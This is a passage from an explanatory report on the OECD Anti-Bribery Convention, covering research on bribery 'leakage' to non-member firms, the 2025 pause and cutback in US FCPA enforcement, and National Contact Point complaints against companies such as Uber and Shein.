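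The fall came from companies whose home governments had investigated or punished at least one foreign bribe in the previous year. Their bribery fell by about eight points from its earlier level, and by 22.5 points relative to companies from non-member countries. Bribery by companies from the other member countries stayed level while bribery by companies from non-member countries rose. Jensen and Malesky think fear for their reputation held these member-country companies back, since they had little to fear from prosecutors at home.

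The best support for that idea comes from a comparison of Japan and South Korea, which belong to the Convention, with Taiwan and Singapore, which do not. All four are rich Asian exporters, and Taiwan's dispute with China makes joining international organisations very hard, so its absence is weak evidence of its attitude to bribery. Japanese and Korean companies did about 21 points better than Taiwanese and Singaporean ones after 2010, although Transparency International considered Japan and South Korea poor enforcers. Reputation is still hard to separate from fear of prosecution, because a Japanese company may also worry about foreign prosecutors.

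The study could not reach a firm conclusion about government contracts. The survey asked companies about kickbacks in the past year, so there was no earlier record to show whether their behavior changed after Phase 3. Companies from member countries paid kickbacks less often, by about 14 points in the preferred estimate, but the difference was not consistently significant, and few foreign companies in Vietnam bid for government contracts.

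The clearest evidence that the Convention reduced bribery concerns payments for licences, although its negotiators cared most about contracts. Some of these payments look like the small facilitation payments that the Convention's commentaries exclude. Jensen and Malesky reply that Vietnamese law forbids the payments and that some of them bought access to restricted industries. Even so, these bribes were smaller than the ones the Convention was aimed at.

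The list also treats hiring a local law firm as harmless, though companies often pay bribes through such firms. A company that stopped paying officials directly and had its lawyer pay them instead would be counted as a success.

### Why outsiders might bribe more

Jensen and Malesky had expected member companies to bribe less. They had not expected the others to bribe more, and they left open whether the Convention had reduced bribery or only moved it around. They returned to the question with two colleagues in a paper by Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021), *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, which uses a formal model to show how a treaty can do both at once. Without the algebra, the argument goes like this:

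1. Officials control things that companies want, such as licences and contracts. A company pays a bribe when what it expects to gain is worth more than the cost of the bribe and the risk of punishment.
2. The Convention adds to that risk, but only for companies whose home country enforces it. Some of them stop bribing, and some stay out of corrupt markets altogether.
3. The contract is worth as much as before, but fewer companies are now willing to pay for it. An outside company that offers a bribe has a better chance of winning.
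4. Some outside companies that would not have bribed before now find it worthwhile. These tend to be the less productive ones, because a company that could win a fair competition has less need to pay.
5. The better the Convention works on its members, the larger the opening for everyone else.

Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, write the third step as E(v) = p × b, where E(v) is the expected value of trying to win the business, p is the chance of success and b is the benefit. Suppose a contract is worth $1 million in profit and a bribe costs $150,000, including the risk of getting caught. An outside company facing nine equally matched rivals, all ready to bribe, has a one in ten chance of winning if it bribes too. Its expected benefit is $100,000, less than the cost of the bribe, so it doesn't bribe. If enforcement in their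 home countries makes five of those rivals stop bribing, its chance rises to one in five and its expected benefit to $200,000, so it bribes.

In the model, some member companies also hide their bribes by paying through intermediaries. Chapman and colleagues found signs of this in Vietnam, where companies from enforcing countries were more likely to conceal bribes by subcontracting to local businesses. The share of foreign companies and capital coming from those countries also fell after Phase 3 began. The earlier survey compared companies that entered before 2010 with companies that entered afterwards, so if those most inclined to bribe stayed away, the average would have improved even if no company had changed its behaviour.

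All of this assumes that companies react to the risk of getting caught. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues tested that assumption with 2,506 people in nine countries. A player in the role of investor could offer a bribe to one in the role of public servant, and an accepted bribe cost a third player money. In some games a monitor could report the offer. A monitor who reported lost 5 points, and the investor then had an even chance of losing 20. If all players were selfish, monitors would never report and investors would have nothing to fear.

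Investors nevertheless offered significantly fewer bribes when there was a monitor, and their expectations of being reported explained the change. They thought German monitors were the most likely to report them, but American monitors were. The experiment was an online game played for small sums, so it tests the reasoning behind the Convention rather than the Convention itself. But it does suggest that enforcement deters companies only when they hear about it, which is a reason to publish reviews.

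### A worked example

Leakage is a problem for difference-in-differences, which uses outsiders to estimate what would have happened without the Convention. If the Convention makes outsiders bribe more, their behavior no longer gives a valid estimate.

Suppose there are three hypothetical markets that differ only in how much companies from reviewed countries compete with outside companies. In every market, each group pays 20 bribes a year. Tougher enforcement then halves the number paid by companies from reviewed countries.

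| Competition | Reviewed countries' bribes | Outsiders' bribes | Total bribes | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 to 10 | 20 to 20 | 40 to 30 | −10 |
| Some | 20 to 10 | 20 to 25 | 40 to 35 | −15 |
| Heavy | 20 to 10 | 20 to 30 | 40 to 40 | −20 |

In the market with heavy competition, the Convention has not helped the people who live there, because officials collect as many bribes as before from different companies. The measured effect is still the largest of any market, at −20, because the method adds the outsiders' increase to the insiders' decrease. A researcher who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that the Convention worked best there.

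The table also suggests a way to separate true improvement from leakage. If there is no leakage where companies do not compete, the −10 in the first row is the true improvement, and anything beyond it in the other rows is leakage.

### The worldwide test

Crippa and colleagues applied this reasoning to 195 countries between 2000 and 2019. They started with 1,445 known or alleged cases in which a company from one country had bribed an official in another. They dropped the 787 cases that first came to light in the company's own country, because active prosecutors there could make its companies look more corrupt than they were. The official's country had exposed 307 of the remaining 658 cases, the United States 231 and other countries 120.

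They then compared companies from countries that had entered Phase 3 with companies from countries that had not, including parties to the Convention still awaiting review. Before Phase 3, the gap between the groups was steady. Afterwards, companies from reviewed countries were involved in fewer cases relative to the other group, and the difference was consistently significant after about four years. Six years after the review, a reviewed country's companies were involved in about one fewer case a year, relative to the other group, than before it. Their average before Phase 3 was 0.74 cases a year, so the change amounts to 135 per cent of that average. The number of cases cannot fall below zero, so part of the change must be a rise among the other companies, or a rise that the reviewed companies avoided.

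Phase 2, which also involved a visit and a public report, had no detectable effect in the same test. Parties pursued 259 bribery cases in the five years before 2010 and 641 in the five years starting in 2010. Both facts fit the finding from Vietnam that companies respond when their governments start bringing cases.

To separate the improvement from the leakage, the researchers measured how far companies from each country competed with outsiders in each foreign market. Their measure combines how similar the two countries' exports are with how much of the market's imports the outside country supplies. They then divided pairs of countries into three equal groups, from least to most competition.

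Where there was little competition, Phase 3 cut cases by about 0.0007 a year for each pair of countries. The number is tiny because most pairs have no known bribery case in most years, but it equals the average for pairs without Phase 3, so the cut is about 100 per cent. The measured effect was 143 per cent of that average in the middle group and 286 per cent where there was the most competition. If the true improvement is 100 per cent everywhere, leakage accounts for the remaining 43 and 186 per cent, which means that in the most competitive markets outsiders added nearly two bribes for each one that companies from reviewed countries gave up. At that ratio, the total in the last row of the invented example would rise from 40 to nearly 49.

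### How far to trust the estimates

The split between improvement and leakage depends on the assumption that companies from reviewed countries cut their bribery equally in every market. They may have cut it most where they faced strong outside competition, for instance because rivals there were more likely to report them. In the invented example, a drop from 20 bribes to none in the market with heavy competition would also give −20, with no leakage. The Vietnamese survey makes this explanation less likely, because it measured bribery by outsiders directly and found that they, mainly companies from Taiwan and China, were bribing more. But it covers only one country, where other things were also changing.

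The choice of cases may also exaggerate the improvement, by an unknown amount. Crippa and colleagues left out cases that first came to light in the company's home country because they wanted a measure that does not depend on how active its government is. They consider it unlikely that more activity at home affects what other countries find first. But a prosecutor who starts looking harder may discover a bribe that a foreign prosecutor would have exposed a year later. That case then drops out of the count, so the country's companies look cleaner even though they paid just as much in bribes.

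Countries also chose whether to join the Convention, and those that joined may have been turning against bribery anyway. The researchers checked this by comparing reviewed parties only with parties still awaiting review. They found an effect in the same direction, but the sample was so small that they call the result only suggestive.

The timing of Phase 3 is harder to deal with, because it began when American prosecutors were also pursuing foreign companies, which gave those companies a reason to stop bribing whatever their own governments did. Leaving out the cases that the United States had exposed did not overturn the result, but it also did not remove any effect that fear of American prosecutors had on companies' decisions to bribe.

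The three studies are not independent either, since Edmund Malesky is an author of all of them. Two rely on data from Vietnam. The third uses cases from around the world, and their outcomes matched the model's predictions, which supports the model. Both a survey and case records, which have different weaknesses, support the finding that companies bribe less when their own government enforces the law. The size of the leakage is much less certain. The estimates are also averages per pair of countries, so they cannot show whether bribery worldwide rose or fell.

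If leakage is anywhere near as large as the estimate, the Convention's effect on total bribery depends heavily on which countries stay outside it. China, the world's largest exporter, is not a party, and Transparency International's 2022 report put it in the lowest category, with little or no enforcement. India and Singapore are not parties either. Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand asked to join in 2025, and Ukraine is in the process of joining, but a new party would reduce leakage only if it prosecuted its own companies.

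## How much depended on American prosecutors?

A company considering a bribe abroad had to fear prosecution both at home and in the United States, and the studies of Phase 3 could not fully separate the effects of the two threats. Even if a government ratified the Convention, put up with poor reviews and left its exporters alone, the United States might still fine them. When the United States cut back its enforcement in 2025, the other parties began to find out how much the Convention's force had depended on it.

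### The outside penalty

The FCPA covers American companies, any company that lists shares on a US exchange, and any foreign company that takes a step towards a bribe while on US territory. A German or Japanese firm can therefore face American charges over a bribe it paid in a third country.

The prospect of American prosecution changed what a home government gained by doing nothing. Suppose a minister wants to shield a large exporter. If no other country can act, dropping the case protects the company completely. If American prosecutors can take up the case, dropping it may leave it to them. The company would then pay its fine to the US Treasury, and officials whom the minister cannot influence would decide which records to demand and which managers to charge. Prosecuting at home therefore starts to look safer.

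Siemens settled with American authorities for $800 million in 2008, more than fifteen times the next largest FCPA settlement at the time, according to *Pattern or Paranoia* (2026), a legal study of US enforcement. Germany announced a parallel settlement with the company. Washington Monthly's *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law* (2012) listed the ten companies that had paid the largest FCPA settlements, which totaled nearly $3.2 billion. Only one of the ten, KBR, was American.

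American prosecutors needed the Convention too. Brewster (2017) argues that the treaty was critical to the growth in FCPA cases, because it made the ban on bribery a shared legal principle and so gave the United States a legitimate basis for prosecuting other countries' companies. Prosecutors could then prosecute American firms and their foreign rivals alike, which reduced the law's cost to American business. The threat was still patchy, since the United States has prosecuted only a fraction of the foreign firms within its reach, as Crippa (2023) points out in *Global Firms and Global Sheriffs*.

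### Did American cases make other governments prosecute?

*The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman, 2011) provides the best-known evidence that American prosecutions led other countries to enforce their own foreign bribery laws. Kaczmarek and Newman followed the original OECD signatories of the Convention from 1998 to 2008, recording when American prosecutors first brought an FCPA case against a defendant from each country and when that country first enforced its own law. They used event history analysis, which estimates how likely a country is to bring its first case in a given year if it has not yet done so. Countries whose companies or citizens had faced an American case were about twenty times more likely to enforce their own laws.

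Kaczmarek and Newman suggested three ways this might happen. An American case warns other firms in the country that they could be next, helps investigators there win money and political support, and embarrasses the government, which the opposition can exploit. They pointed to Germany and Britain, which began to enforce their foreign bribery laws only after American authorities had opened cases against Daimler and BAE.

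Those two countries also illustrate the weakness of the argument. Both are large exporters with a great deal of business in corrupt markets, so both were likely to attract American prosecutors and to have cases of their own to bring. Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover*, a draft paper, retested the result with this in mind. They used the OECD's own records for 29 countries up to 2018, ten more years than the original study, and the estimate fell in stages:

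| What Acorn and Allen changed | Effect of an American case on the home country's enforcement |
|---|---|
| Newer, official data | First case about 4.5 times as likely |
| Later cases counted as well as the first | First case about 2.9 times as likely; no reliable effect on later ones |
| Exports to highly corrupt countries taken into account | No reliable effect on any case |

Exports to corrupt countries, by contrast, predicted enforcement well. The twentyfold figure was also based on few events. By the end of 2008, a decade after the first ratifications, only ten of the 33 original signatories other than the United States had completed a foreign bribery case.

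Acorn and Allen's result is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem. In the final row, a first case is still estimated to be about 1.6 times as likely, with a margin of error from roughly half as likely to more than four times as likely. Their method also compares countries whose companies had faced American charges with countries whose companies had not. If the Siemens fine frightened governments everywhere, including those whose companies had not yet been charged, the comparison would miss that effect.

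The same tests provide little evidence that peer review led to prosecutions. Countries that had gone through a Phase 2 or Phase 3 review were not consistently more likely to bring cases than countries that had not. The United States punished many companies that their own governments had left alone, but it is unclear whether this also led those governments to prosecute regularly. The answer affects what was lost when American enforcement fell. If other countries never depended on American cases to start their own, their prosecutions should continue, and the main loss is the American cases themselves.

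### The pause

On 5 February 2025 the new Attorney General, Pamela Bondi, told prosecutors to focus on foreign bribery that helped drug cartels and other international criminal groups. Five days later President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in FCPA enforcement, a review of every open case and new guidelines for future ones. The order described enforcement as a barrier to American commerce abroad. The United States had the same treaty obligations in Trump's first term. He had criticised the FCPA before that term too, yet enforcement stayed strong throughout it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FCPA Year in Review 2025 Developments and Predictions for 2026*.

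The OECD Working Group on Bribery met in Paris a month after the order. According to its *Public Summary Record* (2025), the US delegation gave an oral update, other parties expressed concern about what the order meant for the Convention, and the group invited the United States to report back in June. The group also agreed to write to ministers in Norway and Spain about slow reforms, rejected Poland's action plan as insufficient, and summoned Denmark's ambassador because Denmark had submitted two reports late.

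On 9 June, 119 days into the pause, the Justice Department issued its guidelines and resumed enforcement. Paul Weiss, a US law firm, lists four things that prosecutors must now weigh:

- whether the bribery has links to cartels or international criminal organisations;
- whether it deprived "specific and identifiable" American companies of a fair chance to compete;
- whether it threatens national security, for instance through control of ports or critical minerals;
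- how serious the misconduct was.

The second is the hardest to reconcile with the Convention's Article 5 ban on weighing national economic interest. If an American company wins a contract through bribery and the only losing bidders are French and Korean, no American company has been harmed, so the case gets lower priority. The department can reply that every prosecutor has to set priorities and that the guidelines forbid targeting companies by nationality. But US prosecutors had not generally weighed economic interests before, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025). Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2025* (2025) suggested that other parties to the Convention could call the wording a breach of Article 5.

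### What happened to the cases

The Justice Department dropped about half of its open FCPA investigations during the review and ended at least four agreements with companies early, according to Paul Weiss. Its FCPA unit shrank from 32 prosecutors in 2024 to 22 in 2025. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which brings civil cases under the same law, appears to have disbanded its FCPA unit without announcing it. It brought no FCPA cases in 2025, for the first time since 1999, according to Jaeger in *Compliance Week*.

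The Justice Department resolved two corporate cases in 2025, which Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) called the fewest in many years. In one, it declined to charge the insurer Liberty Mutual, which gave up its profits from the conduct. In the other, the Guatemalan subsidiary of a Luxembourg telecoms company agreed to pay $118 million for bribing members of Guatemala's congress, partly with a drug trafficker's money. Prosecutors also charged five people and won convictions of three at trial.

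Enforcement stayed slow in 2026. In March American and French authorities jointly settled a case against a medical device company. In July Scoular, a Nebraska grain trader, accepted a $10 million deferred prosecution agreement in a case involving inadvertent payments to a drug cartel, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ and Agricultural Company Enter $10 Million Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. By mid-July the SEC had still brought no new FCPA case, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

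The department also tried to drop its most prominent case, the 2024 charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani over an alleged $265 million scheme to bribe Indian officials for solar power contracts. In May 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss the charges, and it later argued that India was better placed to deal with the matter, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026). Adani's lawyers had mentioned a $10 billion investment in the United States during settlement talks, but the department said this played no part in its decision. Whatever its motive, the department's argument conflicts with the reason for outside penalties, which mattered most when the government closest to a case might not act.

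By autumn 2026, most of the American activity concerned individuals and old conduct. One person who pleaded guilty that October had worked for an aircraft maintenance company that settled its own case in 2012, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). Foreign bribery cases take years to build, so convictions in 2026 mostly reflect investigations that began long before the pause. The investigations the department closed in 2025 would have produced cases in 2027 and later, so the absence of those cases will not be obvious until then.

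The United States still takes an interest in other countries' enforcement. In July 2026 it imposed a 25 per cent tariff on Brazilian imports, partly on the ground that Brazil did too little against bribery and corruption. The tariff is also an outside penalty, but it falls on every Brazilian exporter, including those that never paid a bribe.

### Who has stepped in

In March 2025 British, French and Swiss prosecutors announced a joint taskforce on international corruption. It has no shared jurisdiction, and each country must still formally request evidence from the others. It has not yet produced joint cases, according to *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (2026), by Nicola Bonucci, formerly the OECD's director for legal affairs, and Juliana Maia Daniel, a lawyer in São Paulo.

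The three countries have done more separately than together. France settled a case in late 2025 with Estonia and Ukraine, and Swiss prosecutors have continued their cases against companies. In May 2026 Ultra Electronics, a British defence company, agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs for failing to prevent bribery in Oman and Algeria. It was the SFO's first such agreement in five years, and it used the offence Parliament created in 2010. In June, however, a London jury acquitted a former Nigerian oil minister in another bribery case.

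Outside the taskforce, Germany's government introduced a bill in April 2026 to raise the maximum fine from €10 million to €40 million for a company whose manager commits an intentional offence. The Working Group had been pressing Germany on company liability and asked in March 2025 for an early report on it. The EU also adopted a directive on corruption in April 2026, though three former chairs of the Working Group had already criticised the European Commission's rules as weak. Countries where officials took the bribes are also acting. In October 2026 Brazil reached a settlement of about R$69 million with a Swiss printing company over payments made between 2008 and 2011.

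China could matter more than any of these, because an enforced Chinese ban would reduce leakage. On 28 August 2026 its legislature published a draft law on cross-border corruption. The draft covers bribes that Chinese companies pay abroad, and bribes by foreign companies if there is a link to China. Companies would have to run compliance programmes and report suspected violations. Morrison Foerster's *China’s Draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law* (2026) notes that the draft creates no new penalties except for failures in those programmes, and leaves bribery to existing criminal and civil law. The draft would also forbid people in China to help a foreign investigation without official approval, as several Chinese laws already do. The firm expected the law to pass within months.

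Even if China enforces the law vigorously, no foreign examiner will visit Beijing to ask which companies the authorities spared. A Chinese prosecutor could use the law against foreign competitors and leave Chinese state firms alone. Nothing in the draft shows such an intention, but an outsider would have little way to tell.

None of this yet replaces what the United States used to do. Drago Kos, a former chair of the Working Group, sees France, Britain and Switzerland moving into the gap. Bonucci and Daniel agree that this shift is visible but call the new arrangement untested. The fine on Ultra shows that Britain will punish a British company. It is harder to punish companies whose own governments protect them, and to do so regularly enough that those governments take notice. That requires broad jurisdiction and many investigators. The American budget request for 2026 would make it harder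 still, because it proposed removing Justice Department attachés from France, England, Germany and Italy, among other places.

### Planning the next round of reviews

While this was happening, the Working Group was designing Phase 5, its next round of reviews. It collected written submissions from 22 April to 25 May 2026 and met in Paris in June with business representatives, defence lawyers, academics and campaigners. Bonucci and Daniel took part and raised two objections to how the group now monitors countries.

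The current reviews are already tailored to each country, and many participants wanted to tailor them further. Bonucci and Daniel warned against giving a country a lighter review because of its past record, since an established enforcer can quickly scale back enforcement. The United States is an example. The Working Group had praised American enforcement in its last full review of the country, according to Mondaq's *OECD Working Group Commends US Efforts to Improve FCPA Enforcement*.

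The other concerns statistics. The group relies heavily on enforcement figures that governments supply about themselves, which are least reliable when a government stops enforcing or reports selectively. The figures also arrive late. Those that the OECD published in January 2026 end in December 2024, six weeks before the pause, and show enforcement continuing steadily. Law firms' newsletters had already reported the change.

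Bonucci and Daniel want the group to check official figures against media reports, campaigners' case lists and lawyers' observations throughout the cycle. Organisations such as Transparency International and the International Bar Association would each name a contact to send evidence in a common format before every meeting. The group's budget is tight, but this would need no new body and very little money. It would also protect informants, some of whom risk retaliation for reporting a government's failures.

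Outside sources can also miss closed cases. When the Justice Department closed its inquiries into Bombardier, Stryker and Toyota in 2025, the public found out because those companies file reports for investors. A privately owned company has no such duty, and neither its lawyers nor the government has much reason to disclose that its case was closed.

### Did peer review restrain the United States?

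The evidence that the Working Group influenced the decision to end the pause is mainly its timing. The pause could have lasted 180 days, and some people expected an extension. The department ended it after 119, just before the June meeting, and the head of its Criminal Division then led a delegation to Paris. *Top Five Takeaways from the 2025 FCPA Year in Review Webinar*, published by Ethixbase360, which sells compliance services, also notes the coincidence. A government indifferent to the Working Group could have stayed away, or kept the pause and let other delegates complain. Congress has not repealed the FCPA, and prosecutors still bring some cases.

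Mark Pieth argues that public criticism can work even on powerful members. At a January 2026 webinar, he cited the group's success in making Britain and Sweden reverse political decisions to drop bribery cases, according to an AI-generated summary in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Transcript and Summary of Webinar on Challenges Facing the OECD Antibribery Convention* (2026). This overstates the group's success with Britain, which changed its law but never reopened the BAE case.

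The evidence on the other side is stronger. The president's order had already required new guidelines, so the department may have just finished early. The guidelines it took to Paris contained the test that is hard to reconcile with Article 5. Case numbers did not recover after the meeting, and by August 2026 Bonucci and Daniel were saying that the United States had reduced both its caseload and its engagement with the group. *A Year Later* (Nephew, 2026) reaches a similar judgement about American enforcement and leadership.

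The group's public response was also milder than the statement of serious concern it had issued about Britain within weeks of the SFO dropping a single investigation. In March 2025, a month after the United States suspended enforcement of an entire law, the group invited it to report back, according to the summary record. The delegates may have judged that a quiet approach would keep the Americans involved. If so, they seem to have gained at most a shorter pause in enforcement, and their approach may not have contributed to that.

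The difference in power probably explains much of this. When Britain ignored the Working Group, British companies still had to worry about American prosecutors, as BAE found in 2010. The nearest equivalent for an American company would be a large fine in London or Paris. British or French prosecutors would often need documents held in the United States to win such a case, and would have to request them from the Justice Department.

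## What happens when someone complains to a National Contact Point?

The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises have no prosecutors, unlike the Anti-Bribery Convention, which relies on them and lost force when the busiest cut back. A union, a campaign group or an individual who thinks a company has ignored the Guidelines can complain to a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that each adherent government runs. The NCP cannot fine the company, award damages or order anyone to attend a meeting. It can offer to mediate, and if that fails it can publish its view of what the company did.

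### An office for standards that companies may ignore

Governments adopted the Guidelines in 1976 and established NCPs in 1984, at first only to promote the Guidelines. An update in 2000 added the complaint procedure. Complaints are officially called "specific instances". According to the OECD's annual report for 2025, the NCPs took six years to receive their first 100 complaints but received 120 in 2025, more than double the previous record.

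A binding Decision requires governments to run an office for rules that companies don't have to follow. Companies never signed the Guidelines, so governments could not hold them to anything without passing laws. Governments could only bind themselves, so they promised one another to promote the Guidelines and hear complaints. A government that did this alone would have exposed its own companies, but not their foreign competitors, to criticism. Following the Guidelines is voluntary, but a company cannot stop an NCP from looking into whether it followed them.

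### The five steps

An NCP can take up a complaint about any company that operates in or from its country, even if the harm happened somewhere else. Since 2000, NCPs have handled complaints about events in more than 110 countries and territories, including many whose governments do not adhere to the Guidelines. Often several NCPs could take the same case, so they first agree which of them will lead. In 2025, NCPs closed 15 cases in which the company had its headquarters in one adherent country and the problem arose in another. The NCP in the headquarters country led two-thirds of them. This makes sense because complainants often want head office to change its policy, but it leaves the case with the government that may have the most reason to protect the company.

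The lead NCP then makes an initial assessment of whether the issues deserve further examination, without yet deciding who is right. NCPs closed 56 cases in 2025 and rejected 26 of them at this stage. They accepted 12 of the 14 complaints from campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs), but only 11 of the 28 from individuals. The OECD suggests that individuals may find it hard to build a case and may misunderstand what NCPs can do. Rejections will probably increase, because individuals filed 71 per cent of new complaints in 2025, up from 23 per cent the year before. NCPs have asked for training in handling complaints written by AI and disputes between one worker and one employer.

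If the NCP accepts a case, it offers its "good offices", which usually means mediation. Both sides must agree to take part and agree on the terms of reference. NCPs held mediation in 40 per cent of the cases they accepted. When the parties reached no agreement, the most common reason was that the company had declined to take part.

In the fourth step, the NCP publishes a final statement. If the parties have not agreed, the statement nearly always recommends changes to the company's conduct. Some NCPs also determine whether the company observed the Guidelines. They did so seven times in 2025, and each time found that the company had not. Only seven of the 52 NCPs have made such a determination in the past three years.

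The last step is follow-up, usually about a year later, when the NCP asks what the company has done. NCPs planned follow-up in 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported following up on recommendations in only six cases. Two companies had carried out all the recommendations and two had carried out none. In the other two cases, the NCP recorded what each side said and drew no conclusion.

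The table shows what happened to the cases that NCPs closed in 2025. Most began well before that year, since a concluded case took 29 months on average, against a target of 12 to 14. Some counts are calculated from the OECD's percentages.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Closed in 2025 | 56 |
| Rejected at initial assessment | 26 |
| Accepted | 30 |
| Accepted cases that went to mediation | 12 |
| Accepted cases that ended in agreement | 7 |
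| Accepted cases that ended without agreement | 23 |
| No agreement, but with recommendations | 22 |
| No agreement, with a determination against the company | 7 |

The OECD also says that only 25 per cent of mediations led to agreement. That is three of the 12 mediations, so the other four of the seven agreements must have come about in some other way. *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape*, the OECD's report for the previous year, 2024, shows how this can happen. It also counts seven agreements. Four came from mediation, and in two cases the parties had reached agreement outside the NCP process. The complaints may have pushed those parties towards private settlements, but the NCPs did not broker them.

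Mediation has become less successful. It produced eight agreements from 11 attempts in 2023, four from seven in 2024 and three from 12 in 2025. NCPs may now be persuading more reluctant companies to attend, which would lower the success rate but would not explain why the number of agreements also fell.

### Uber before the Dutch NCP

In April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers (IAATW), which represents drivers' organisations on several continents, complained to the Dutch NCP about Uber. The complaint covered drivers' pay, hours and safety, and how Uber blocked or closed their accounts, in seven countries including India, Nigeria and the UK. The alliance wanted an agreement that committed Uber to due diligence, the process by which a company identifies, prevents and accounts for harm linked to its business. It and its member unions also wanted to take part in that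 process.

The Dutch NCP consulted its counterparts in Costa Rica, the UK and the United States. They agreed that it should lead because a Dutch subsidiary of Uber signs the contracts with drivers in several of the countries, according to the OECD's record of the case. The NCP accepted the complaint in 2022. Both sides then accepted its good offices, but mediation never began because they could not agree on the terms of reference. The NCP examined the issues itself and published its findings on 21 May 2025, four years after the alliance complained.

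The NCP found that Uber had fallen short in three ways. Uber had not done enough due diligence on earnings, despite a significant risk that drivers earned less than a living wage. Its process for closing accounts was not transparent enough and gave drivers no effective way to complain, which mattered more because algorithms made some of the decisions and drivers alleged racial bias. Uber had also not properly consulted drivers and their representatives. The NCP recommended, among other things, that Uber choose a recognised method for calculating a living wage and set a timetable for reaching it in each country or region.

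The NCP had no mandate to decide whether the drivers were employees, and it did not need to, because the Guidelines expect due diligence for workers whatever contract they have. *Due Diligence and the Solo Self-Employed* (van der Neut, 2025), a commentary by a Dutch labour lawyer, says the NCP had never before found a breach affecting self-employed workers in such detail. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees (Eurofound, *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers*), which made the NCP's finding more useful to drivers.

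The alliance did not get the agreement it wanted and the procedure brought drivers no money, but it produced an official document that supported much of the alliance's case. The head of an Indian member union welcomed the recommendation on living wages, according to a press release by the IAATW (2025).

The Dutch data protection authority objected to some of the same conduct as the National Contact Point, but only the privacy regulator had a law with penalties to apply. It fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French privacy regulator that worked with it. Uber called the fine disproportionate. It said that computers had never decided to close an account permanently, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, as Euronext's *Dutch regulator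 fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions* reports.

### Shein before the French NCP

In June 2023 two French members of parliament complained to the French NCP about Shein, an online fashion retailer that began in China and has its headquarters in Singapore. They cited Greenpeace tests in which 15 per cent of 47 Shein products exceeded EU limits on hazardous chemicals, and an investigation by the campaign group Public Eye, which had found people working up to 75 hours a week for Shein's suppliers. Singapore does not adhere to the Guidelines, but the NCP decided it could hear the case because Shein sold and delivered goods in France and ran temporary shops there.

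The NCP accepted the complaint within three months. Mediation took much longer to arrange, and the parties met only once, on 17 February 2025, at the finance ministry in Paris. They disagreed about every allegation and about Shein's business model as a whole. Shein had given the NCP information about its suppliers, including documents on its audits, but insisted that the NCP keep it from the complainants. The NCP complied and later said it regretted this. The complainants, two politicians, therefore had to argue about evidence they had not seen.

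After the meeting, the NCP sent Shein more questions and gathered public information through French embassies in six countries. Its final statement, *SHEIN in France* (2025), found that Shein did not comply with several chapters of the Guidelines. On the environment, for example, Shein had no structured map of the risks its business created, and its greenhouse gas emissions had almost doubled between 2022 and 2023 despite its promises to cut them. *Intertwining Legal and Voluntary Sustainability Disputes*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, reports that Shein had also declined to give detailed information about its finances and governance, saying it was not listed on a stock exchange.

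Shein rejected the findings and complained that the process had not always been neutral because the NCP had consulted only known critics, as Retail Gazette's *Shein* (2025) reports. This complaint has some merit, since the two sector experts whom the NCP heard in 2024 represented French women's ready-to-wear companies and the French fashion and luxury industry, which compete with Shein. Shein also objected that the NCP had criticised it under EU laws that did not yet apply. The NCP had acknowledged that some of these laws were in force but did not yet fully apply, and said that companies could prepare for them.

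Shein published more about its supply chain while the case was running, including a supplier code of conduct, and the NCP took this as a sign of its influence. But Shein had already issued sustainability reports for 2021 and 2022 and was also under pressure from regulators, so it is unclear how much the NCP contributed to the change. The statement does not show that conditions had improved for the workers in the complaint. The complainants gained a finding that others could use. A committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, cited it in a text on e-commerce platforms, and TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, used it to call for concrete changes.

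As with Uber, the fines came from authorities other than the NCP. In July 2025, while the NCP was finishing its statement, a Shein subsidiary accepted a €40 million fine from the French consumer protection authority for misleading customers with its discounts and environmental claims. French authorities imposed further fines of nearly €22.5 million in 2026 over issues such as returns and product information, and Shein planned to contest them, according to an AI-generated summary in Caixin Global's *Shein fined 26 million by French watchdog for consumer violations* (2026).

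### What complainants end up with

An agreement between the parties does not guarantee a result, as a case before the Norwegian NCP shows. In July 2021 the research group SOMO complained on behalf of 474 organisations in Myanmar about the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor, which planned to sell its Myanmar business to a Lebanese investment group. The complainants said that Telenor had not properly examined the risks of the sale or consulted the people it affected. In mediation, the parties signed a memorandum agreeing to commission an independent study and to explore a relief scheme for people whose digital records put them at risk. They then disagreed about the scheme. In December 2025, more than four years after the complaint, the NCP found that Telenor's due diligence had been insufficient and recommended that it keep working on the scheme, which did not yet exist.

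A British case ended differently. In 2019 three NGOs complained to the UK NCP that Bonsucro, a body that certifies sustainable sugar, had readmitted the Thai sugar group Mitr Phol despite allegations of human rights abuses in Cambodia. Mediation failed, and in January 2022 the NCP found that Bonsucro had not done proper due diligence or used its influence over its member. When the NCP followed up in September 2024, the parties started talking again. In 2025, about six years after the complaint, they told the NCP that they had reached an agreement on the underlying issues. The OECD does not give the agreement's terms.

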